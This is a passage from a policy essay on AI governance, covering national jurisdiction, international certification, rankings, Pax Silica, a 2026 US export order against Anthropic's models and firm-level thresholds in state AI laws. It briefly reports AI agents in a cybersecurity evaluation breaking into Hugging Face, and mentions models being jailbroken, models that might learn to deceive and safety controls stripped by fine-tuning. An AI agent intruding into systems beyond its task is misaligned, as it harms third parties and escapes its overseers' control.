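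The Cold War had helped both countries long before this. Wade puts American aid to Taiwan at about $600 million a year between 1951 and 1965, in 2016 prices, the most per person anywhere. South Korea sent 320,000 troops to fight in Vietnam and received grants, loans, technology and favourable access to markets in return. The United States let both countries protect their industries and keep them locally owned, while buying their exports. But the main aid programmes ended in the mid-1960s, about twenty years before TSMC opened. The aid contributed to the chip factories only indirectly, through the industries it helped to build and the customers those industries found in America.

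### Good government or a good position?

One explanation attributes most of the rise of Taiwan and South Korea to the "developmental state", Chalmers Johnson's term for a government that steers private investment into industries it has chosen. Johnson applied it to Japan, and the economist Alice Amsden, Wade and the sociologist Peter Evans extended the argument to other countries. Many governments have protected favoured companies, but Wade thinks those in Taiwan and South Korea were unusual in attaching conditions, such as a fixed date by which a company had to match imports in price and quality. Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" for the arrangement this required, in which officials were close enough to business to know what was going on but independent enough to withdraw their support. The two governments also suppressed trade unions, which kept wages down. TSMC's founding fits this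 account well, since private investors showed little enthusiasm for the company.

World-systems analysts put more weight on a country's position in the world economy. They expect a few countries to rise in any period, either because a powerful state wants them to, which Wallerstein called promotion by invitation, or because they take over a process that companies in the core are leaving. Memory chips fit the second route reasonably well. By the mid-1980s, Japanese competition had cut profits so much that most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

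TSMC fits Wallerstein's account only at the beginning, when making other people's chips looked unglamorous and American designers were glad to hand it over. According to Wallerstein, such processes become more competitive and less profitable as they move out of the core, but contract chipmaking became much more concentrated after it moved to Taiwan. A world-systems analyst can answer that a monopolised process is core-like by definition, wherever it happens, so Taiwan now has a core-like process. That answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the prediction about what happens to a process when it moves.

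Wade combines the two explanations. He thinks government policy mattered, but also describes the East Asian economies as enjoying "empire preference" in the American market. His best evidence is the Philippines, a former American colony where Washington saw no comparable communist threat. American officials there supported exports of farm goods and raw materials and left the landlords in place, and the country remained peripheral. The comparison is suggestive, but the countries differed in too many other ways. Japan, for example, had put between 50% and 70% of Korean and Taiwanese children into elementary school by 1940. Wade says there is "no knock-out evidence" on what the governments' interventions achieved.

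Charles Gore thinks the whole argument over states and markets neglects the global context. In *Methodological Nationalism and the Misunderstanding of East Asian Industrialisation* (1996), he points out that East Asian governments analysed their economies in that context, while the dominant theory of development credited their success mainly to internal factors. In *The Rise and Fall of the Washington Consensus* (2000), he explains how a method can build in that conclusion. Economists compared growth rates across countries using mainly national variables, such as trade policy, and usually assumed that any country could find foreign buyers at prices its own exports didn't affect. With world demand left out, only differences between countries remained to explain why some grew faster.

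This is a fair criticism of those studies, and it also applies to accounts of the developmental state that leave out American policy. But strong world demand can't explain why South Korea grew faster than the Philippines if both could sell into the same market. Only a difference in access could explain that, and researchers can measure access and include it in a comparison of countries.

Kvangraven argues that South Korea supports dependency research because it escaped several of the constraints the theory identifies. It had foreign money to cover its trade deficits, bought licences for technology, and kept ownership at home. Her comparison with Indonesia strengthens the argument, which would be too convenient if it rested on South Korea alone. Indonesia had oil revenue and Western aid but remained dependent on Japanese companies for technology. Its manufacturing grew from about 9% of the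 economy in 1960 to 24% in 2012 without producing much technological capability. Her list of constraints therefore distinguishes between two countries that both industrialised, although she applied it after the fact. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which countries will rise next.

Better evidence would come from countries with similar access to American customers and different governments, or the reverse. Evans compared the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India, which at least holds the industry constant, but the three countries also had very different relations with the United States. Hong Kong and Singapore help a little. Hong Kong's government mostly left industry alone and Singapore relied on foreign multinationals, yet both became rich, so the Taiwanese and Korean policies can't have been the only route to wealth. Pakistan received substantial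 American aid as a Cold War ally and stayed poor, so American support is evidently not enough on its own. Early loan contracts and order books would also help, by showing whether Samsung and TSMC could have built their factories without the state and how much they sold to American buyers.

The rise of Taiwan and South Korea counts against the strictest version of the world-systems argument, in which one country can move up only if another moves down. Japanese memory makers did lose most of their market, largely to Korean ones. But American chip designers gained from TSMC, and Nvidia became the largest of them without owning a chip factory. The history of Taiwan's chip industry does support, at almost every step, the milder claim that Taiwan's success depended on what happened elsewhere.

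### Where comparing countries works

Comparing countries is still useful. Kvangraven herself defends national units, because colonial rule and later policy left different structures of production in different countries. An Indian minister could also learn from Wade's research on public infrastructure agencies in South Korea and India, whatever the structure of the world economy. The Korean agency gave its staff many incentives to serve its objectives. Its Indian counterpart gave almost none, and some of its staff threatened farmers and other clients with poor service unless they paid bribes.

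National governments make most of the laws, taxes and spending decisions that a policy study is about, and they can change them. Alon Levy, who writes about public transport, makes this case in *The Country is the Natural Unit of Policy Analysis*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Pedestrian Observations. Even in the unusually decentralised United States, the federal government accounts for most taxation and spending. The European Union's budget is tiny by comparison. Party politics is also national. German conservatives run advertisements across the country attacking the left's record in Berlin, but nobody in Finland attacks the Finnish Greens for what the German Greens did. Infrastructure follows national borders too, and by Levy's figures, international high-speed trains from France cost about twice as much per passenger-kilometre as domestic ones.

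Levy argues mainly against Americans who compare single states to European countries and urbanists who prefer metropolitan regions. The essay is persuasive against both, but it does much less to rebut Wallerstein, because showing that a country is a better unit than a province doesn't show that countries are independent of one another. Levy also grants that the EU has a large role in technical regulation, such as standards for trains, so even within policy the best unit depends on who makes the rule.

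The argument works best where a policy's causes and effects mostly stay inside the country. If Boston learned to build rail tunnels as Paris does, Boston could reasonably expect some of the same benefits, and Paris would lose nothing. Chipmaking is different because a government that copied Taiwan's policies today would have to win customers from TSMC, which found its first customers when no other company specialised in manufacturing other firms' chip designs. This supports Hobday's (2011) warning in *Learning from Asia's Success* that recommending Asian models to other poor countries is a grave mistake.

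## What does AI governance see, and miss, when the unit is the state?

National governments make most of the binding rules on AI. A researcher who takes the state as the unit of analysis can find out which rules exist and who could change them. Finding out what the rules achieve is harder, because the companies, chips and users that a government wants to regulate are often in other countries. The government's power over them depends first on whether it can claim legal jurisdiction.

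### How far a state's law extends

A state can regulate what happens on its territory, such as the running of a data centre. It can also regulate its citizens and the companies incorporated there, even when they act abroad. Many states also claim the right to regulate foreign conduct that has serious effects at home. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, an American court held that American competition law covered an agreement between foreign companies if they meant it to affect American imports and it did. A state can also set conditions for selling in its market. The sale happens on its territory, but the conditions may concern what the seller did elsewhere, such as how it trained a model.

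Several states can claim authority over the same event. In the invented case of the Chinese developer that rents a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia has authority over the site, Singapore over the operator and China over the developer. The United States might also claim authority because of the chips' technology, regardless of who owns it. Cremean (2026) describes how American export law extends overseas, partly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

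Governments can claim authority over foreign companies more easily than they can exercise it. Inspectors normally can't work in another country without its consent, so a government needs something within its reach, such as a company's offices, bank accounts or customers. The European Union relies on customers, applying its AI Act to any company that offers AI systems to people in the EU, wherever the company is (Weymouth 2025, *Digital Disintegration*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can test a model, make the provider restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

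How much these powers matter depends on the company. Suppose two developers each have a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so the Commission can fine either at most €300 million. One earns €2.5 billion a year in Europe and the other €200 million. The first would lose far more by leaving than by paying the fine, so it has good reason to stay and comply. For the second, a year of European sales is worth less than the maximum fine. A third developer might earn nothing in Europe and put its model online for anyone to download. The Commission could order it to stop, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

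### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worry that separate national rules will leave gaps, and that governments may regulate their own companies lightly to keep them competitive. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting a common minimum standard.

Leading AI states would first set up their own regulators and help other countries build similar ones. The IAIO would then develop standards with these regulators and check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Participating governments would refuse imports of products whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions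 itself to be certified.

That last condition addresses a familiar weakness of international agreements. A country that punishes a rule-breaker bears the burden while all the others benefit, so each government would rather leave the punishment to another. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they apply by default, and a government that wants to exempt a friendly country has to change its law. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a few large markets left.

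The IAIO would certify states and hold them accountable, but most of the day-to-day rules would apply to companies and to data centres, which are part of the compute supply chain. In one version, each country would license models that took more than about $10^{24}$ calculations to train, and companies that used more than a set amount of compute. It would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and forbid them to serve unlicensed developers.

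Trager and colleagues would not send international inspectors to the companies, because inspectors who learned how a frontier developer trains its models might pass the knowledge on. They think a government is more likely to trust its own regulator with that knowledge. But small countries that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

The scheme also has precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if its government falls short of ICAO standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar audits for money laundering. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations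 rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But engines, radar and navigation also improved greatly after 1944, and a country can comply with FATF without reducing money laundering, which Trager and colleagues admit is hard to measure. The precedents therefore show that governments will accept this kind of audit, but are weaker evidence that the audits work.

AI would also be harder to stop at a border than an airliner, which has to land somewhere and whose origin is easy to see. A chair designed with the help of an uncertified country's model looks like any other chair. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they mention tracking certified timber from forest to shop as one kind of monitoring. Tracking every model that contributed to a product's design would be far more demanding.

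The threat of exclusion also works best on countries much smaller than the group making the threat. If China stayed out, members that enforced the rule strictly would have to turn away a large share of the world's manufactured goods, and they would probably weaken the rule instead. Trager and colleagues expect powerful states to disagree more about AI than they do about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. Their proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

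A dependency theorist would add that the scheme treats compliance as a trait of the country. A small state that hosts an American company's data centre could lose its certificate because it can't make the company open its records. It would then lose access to chips and markets over a failure it had little power to prevent. The IAIO's monitoring service would help it find out what was happening, but the state would still be the one that had to punish the company.

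### What a national ranking adds up

Rankings of countries also treat AI as something each country has. The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, is a well-known example. Its 2024 edition used 122 indicators to compare 83 countries, and it put the United States first, China second and Singapore third. The indicators fall into seven groups: talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial activity. An index of this type is a weighted sum,

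$$S_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the score of country $i$ on indicator $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the compilers give that indicator. Nothing in the sum records whether a country's score depends on anyone else.

Much of a country's AI capacity depends on other countries. Government strategy is mainly a country's own doing, and so is the operating environment, which includes regulation and public attitudes. But infrastructure includes computing that runs on imported chips, often in data centres with foreign operators. Start-ups may have foreign investors, engineers may have trained abroad or work for a foreign company, and researchers often publish with colleagues elsewhere. Even Singapore, with its excellent universities and data centres, has to import its advanced AI chips.

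Country scores show what is available in each place, which is most of what a company needs to know when deciding where to open an office. A minister who wants to know what her country could still do if another government cut it off would need a second column showing how much of each score would remain, and filling it in would require data from other countries.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares countries' rules without ranking them. It leaves out voluntary company commitments, because companies have no mandate to govern, and court rulings, because interpreting a rule doesn't create the duty in it. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules, so researchers can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. These choices are sensible, but they limit the results to published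 civilian rules. The results therefore exclude an unpublished letter from the American government to an American company, which was one of the most important rules of 2026 for users of two leading models in those twenty places.

### States in networks

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman keep the state as the actor but trace its power to its position in a network. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where most others already are. A government with authority over a hub can gather information there (the "panopticon effect") and deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

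Both have happened at SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. It could do so because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and an EU order.

AI has similar hubs. A cloud company can see which customers rent thousands of chips and can close their accounts. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has a record of what people ask and decides who may use it. To use a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and officials that can make the company obey. Farrell and Newman expect states without them to gain much less from the same network position. Their account avoids the main fault of the rankings because it treats power as a relation between those who control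 a hub and those who need it.

Weymouth gives companies a larger role, arguing that a few of them have "infrastructural power" because they control inputs that everyone else needs. For example, most AI developers have built their software on Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, so Nvidia can set terms for the whole industry. Trade agreements are little help to a government that objects, because they were designed to restrain states. Some governments therefore act alone, for instance by banning a foreign platform. Others form what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, in which governments and companies jointly control important inputs and deny them to outsiders.

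The United Arab Emirates offered the United States money and cheap energy for data centres and agreed to adopt American security standards. In return, it got access to Nvidia's best chips. The EU, which has few leading AI companies, uses its market to spread its rules. China builds cloud services and telecommunications networks in partner countries. A country can also belong to several blocs at once. France, for example, follows EU rules while an Emirati fund helps pay for its data centres.

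Weymouth's explanation fits the EU better than the United States. American chip controls mainly target China, and the Gulf deals brought Nvidia large new customers. He allows for this by saying that governments may co-opt powerful companies as well as constrain them. But if helping Nvidia and restraining it both count as responses to its power, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against the theory. Rivalry with China explains the chip controls more simply. Company power is more useful for explaining why heads of government negotiate with chip designers.

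Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains, looks at first like a techno-bloc. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. India followed in February 2026. In June, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) listed Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands among the new signatories, and the European Commission signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI.

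The members include the home countries of ASML, Nvidia and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, so together they could deny outsiders a great deal. So far they have mostly agreed to coordinate. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that in November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration, which set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions. Weymouth's definition requires members to exclude others and to give companies a part in governing, and the number of signatories isn't good evidence of either.

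Taiwan's position in a club of states is also awkward. It makes the chips, but most governments, including the American one, don't formally recognise it as a state. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists Taiwan as a guest and not a member.

The members want to depend less on unreliable suppliers. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"* has a phrase in its headline close to Farrell and Newman's "weaponized interdependence". But a country that replaces Chinese suppliers with American ones still depends on foreign suppliers, and in June 2026 the other members could see what that dependence might mean for them.

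### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreign person could use its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

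The government didn't publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safety controls. Lawfare explains that export law could apply to a service inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the usual public consultation.

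The legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military intelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the second ground odd, because the regulation concerns users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. In July, the head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

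The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

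In one sense this showed state strength. A single letter cut off users on every continent from two of the world's best models within hours. This is strong evidence against Weymouth's claim that the leading AI companies operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation.

But the letter worked because Anthropic is an American company, with its offices, managers and bank accounts in the United States. The same letter to a developer in Beijing would have achieved nothing. The White House's voluntary framework for advanced models has the same limitation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two Chinese models that anyone can download. If Anthropic had been in Shanghai, the American government would have had the same laws and officials but not the same power over Fable 5.

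Some critics go further and say the control couldn't have lasted. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials can track a machine by its serial number but can't do the same with software. That is too strong for a model that people can use only through the developer's servers. Anthropic could easily cut off everyone, but it couldn't cut off only foreigners, so an order about exports also took the models away from Americans. Once people can download a model, the developer can't cut off their access at all.

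Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The security commitments suggest that the government may instead have used the shutdown to get concessions and ended it once it had them. The timing fits both explanations. It would help to know how many customers moved to rival models in those three weeks, and whether Anthropic had offered the same commitments before 12 June. If it had, the shutdown gained the government very little.

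The episode still changed how companies deal with Washington. The Center for American Progress argues that it turned the voluntary framework into de facto licensing. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

Foreign users had even less say. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the order made Anthropic cut off allied governments too. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had become founding members of Pax Silica six months earlier, but membership did not exempt them. A bank in Seoul that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost it without any change in South Korean law, and its managers could not have foreseen this from the country's AI ranking. They would also have trouble planning for another such order, because by October the administration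 still hadn't published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, lists whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments as one of the unanswered questions.

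## What does AI governance see, and miss, when the unit is the firm?

The letter that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 went to one company, but a legislature that wants to regulate frontier developers in general needs a test for who has to comply. The test can be based on the model, such as how much compute went into training it, or on its use, such as whether a bank relies on it to assess loan applications. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the test should be based mainly on the company.

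### The trouble with testing models

Compute thresholds have several advantages. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question in 2023, noted that for a given type of model, more training compute usually means greater ability. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small developers. But Toner and Fist doubted that a threshold could work alone for long, because developers would find creative ways to count their compute. Similarly, many American bank customers split large payments to avoid the reports that banks must file on transactions above $10,000.

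Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and, after an amendment, only those whose training compute cost at least $100 million. No research shows that danger begins at $10^{26}$. Supporters meant the number to roughly describe the generation of models after GPT-4.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. Such a model usually does better the more compute it uses on each request, but a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that use. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A few months later the equally small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at both.

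Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations on its main training run, $2 \times 10^{25}$ on generating artificial examples for the model to learn from, and $2 \times 10^{25}$ on a run that failed. Its total is $7 \times 10^{25}$ if only the main run counts and $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ if everything does, and only the higher figure crosses the threshold. Two states could easily count differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how a regulator should treat a model that keeps learning after release, or a small model whose design came from a larger, regulated model.

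A fixed threshold catches more models as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A regulator with too few experts would then have to spread them across many models that are no longer at the frontier.

Legislators could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, even though the public depends on developers to find them. This objection would be weaker if governments did more of the testing themselves.

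### The trouble with testing uses

Rules about how AI is used avoid the problem of measuring compute, but they apply to far more people. HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other important services. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the wording was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They also say the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, so their example doesn't quite work, but a larger employer would have had the same difficulty.

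Better drafting could fix much of that, but it couldn't answer their other objection, that users can do little about flaws that arise in training. A hospital can check whether its doctors rely too heavily on a chatbot, but it has no good way to find out whether the model has learned to deceive people.

### Risks inside the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare American drug and financial regulation. Drug regulators approve products one at a time, which makes sense because what a maker does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Financial regulators deal largely with the institution, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail.

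They think a frontier developer is more like a bank. An employee might sabotage its security systems, a foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that reviews dangerous experiments. Rules about the features of models would miss all of these risks. A developer may also own two models that are more dangerous together than apart, such as a very capable one that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker one that does. A more recent event supports the argument. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the previous month.

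Their sample trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. Each covered company might regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in its systems. Regulators then wouldn't need to decide whether an updated chatbot is a "new" model, which is an awkward question when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models.

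This is a good argument about what the rules should cover, but the trigger is less simple than it suggests. Google's accountants would have to decide how much of the cost of designing a chip counts as AI research. A fixed sum also goes out of date, in the opposite direction from a compute threshold. If the price of computing halved every two years, $500 million in 2029 would buy what $2 billion bought in 2025, so a company could do more and more without reaching the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators would have to adjust the sum, though they expect less frequent adjustments than with a compute threshold.

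They would also keep some rules on models and uses, and they think a law could sensibly use a trigger based on the model to impose duties on the whole company. They don't say how strict those duties should be, and the options they mention range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Their largest concession concerns a future in which models well behind the frontier are dangerous too. They admit they have no "very good answer" to how governments should regulate those models, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

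### What the laws test

American states have chosen to test both the model and the company. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It settles one of the measurement disputes by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risks of using their models internally. Many of the bill's duties therefore concern what happens inside the company.

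New York's original RAISE Act used a trigger closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such training. It also covered some distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) if the compute cost more than $5 million. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definitions in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no longer mention distillation. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

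Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same two thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it was the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires privately held developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more.

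The EU AI Act applies its criteria to the model and places the duties on the model's provider, whatever the provider's size. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable.

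| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $500 million revenue, for the fuller duties | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act (bill text) | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
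| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ operations | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Because all three states test revenue rather than spending, a start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent most of it on training, but had not yet sold anything, would count as a small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it, and so would the federal law proposed in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI. That proposal combines the $10^{26}$ threshold with $100 million of training expenditure in the past year.

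Politics also shaped which firms California's SB 53 covers. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, a state department will recommend changes every year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

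The three state laws mostly leave each company to decide how safe is safe enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Because the three rivals did much the same thing in the same period, competition between them is at least as likely an explanation as decisions particular to each company's management. An analyst who takes the firm as the unit would look to management, and would miss the competition by studying any one company alone. It can still be right to apply a rule to companies, but if competition is the cause, the rule has to bind all the rivals at once.

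### Six named companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) has no threshold. It applies to the companies that signed it on 29 September 2026, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

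Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines announced in December. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract.

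A list of names makes clear who is covered. But unlike a statutory trigger, it doesn't automatically add a new company that reaches the frontier, and it includes only companies that agreed to sign. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, although they supply much of the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

Nvidia is an odd member of the group because it matters to AI chiefly for the chips it designs, though it also develops models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* mentions Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model released in June 2026 that one independent index scored somewhat below a leading Chinese model. An auditor who checked the safety of Nvidia's models could approve them all without asking who buys its chips.

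### Companies the rules miss

A developer might try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work among several companies. Subsidiaries are easy to catch, because the state laws add together the revenues of affiliates, which are companies where one controls the other or both have the same controlling owner. Three subsidiaries earning $200 million each would count as earning $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts already disregard such divisions in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice.

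Independent partners are harder to classify. Two companies with revenues of $400 million each could share the work of training one model without either controlling the other. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so a court there might treat the partners as one large developer, or it might decide that they were only a supplier and a customer.

A new company that cheaply trains a capable model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations is outside all three state laws without having to hide anything. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Exempting small companies still makes sense, because it avoids the kind of rule Wallerstein described, which only large firms can afford to follow.

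Supporters of firm-level rules can also reply that new dangers usually appear first in the most advanced models, so watching a few companies closely gives everyone else some warning. How much warning depends on how quickly other models catch up, especially those whose weights (the numbers set in training) anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Benchmarks measure general ability, and a dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly. Developers may also notice a danger internally well before release. SB 53 makes large developers send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, but by default only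 every three months, about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

People who have downloaded a model can also train it further to remove its safety controls. An earlier version of the Illinois bill partly addressed this. It would have made anyone unconnected to the original developer who modified a frontier model responsible for the modified version, if they met the law's other conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted that clause, so a court would have to work out from the general definitions who is responsible for a modified model.

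Firm-level rules are still useful here, because a company decides whether to publish the weights. Under SB 53, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so the developer's report on the model is due by the time the weights go online. A government could go further and require safety tests before then. Anything the developer fixes before release is fixed in every copy, at least until someone tampers with that copy.

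Firm-level rules only work on companies that obey them. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, says that the US state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever it is based. On paper, they could therefore cover Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, but neither a state nor the EU, whose AI Act also covers foreign providers, could easily collect a fine from it. The best reply is that the leading closed developers are American, so rules that bind them cover most of the companies where new abilities first appear. That is valuable even if the rules have no effect on Moonshot.

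### Where does a company end?

All of these rules assume that a company's legal boundary roughly matches what it controls. The economist Cecilia Rikap disputes this. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), she describes some large companies as "intellectual monopolies", which turn knowledge that many organisations produce into assets that only they can fully exploit. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), she argues that big technology companies extend their control over AI in this way without having to own the organisations involved.

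University researchers, for example, may write a paper with a company's scientists. Everyone can read the paper, but the company can combine the results with data and computing power that the university lacks. A start-up may take investment from a cloud company and spend much of the money on that company's servers, using software that would be expensive to move elsewhere. The cloud company gains revenue, a share of any profit and an early view of what the start-up needs. An organisation chart leaves out these relationships because it shows the university and the start-up as independent.

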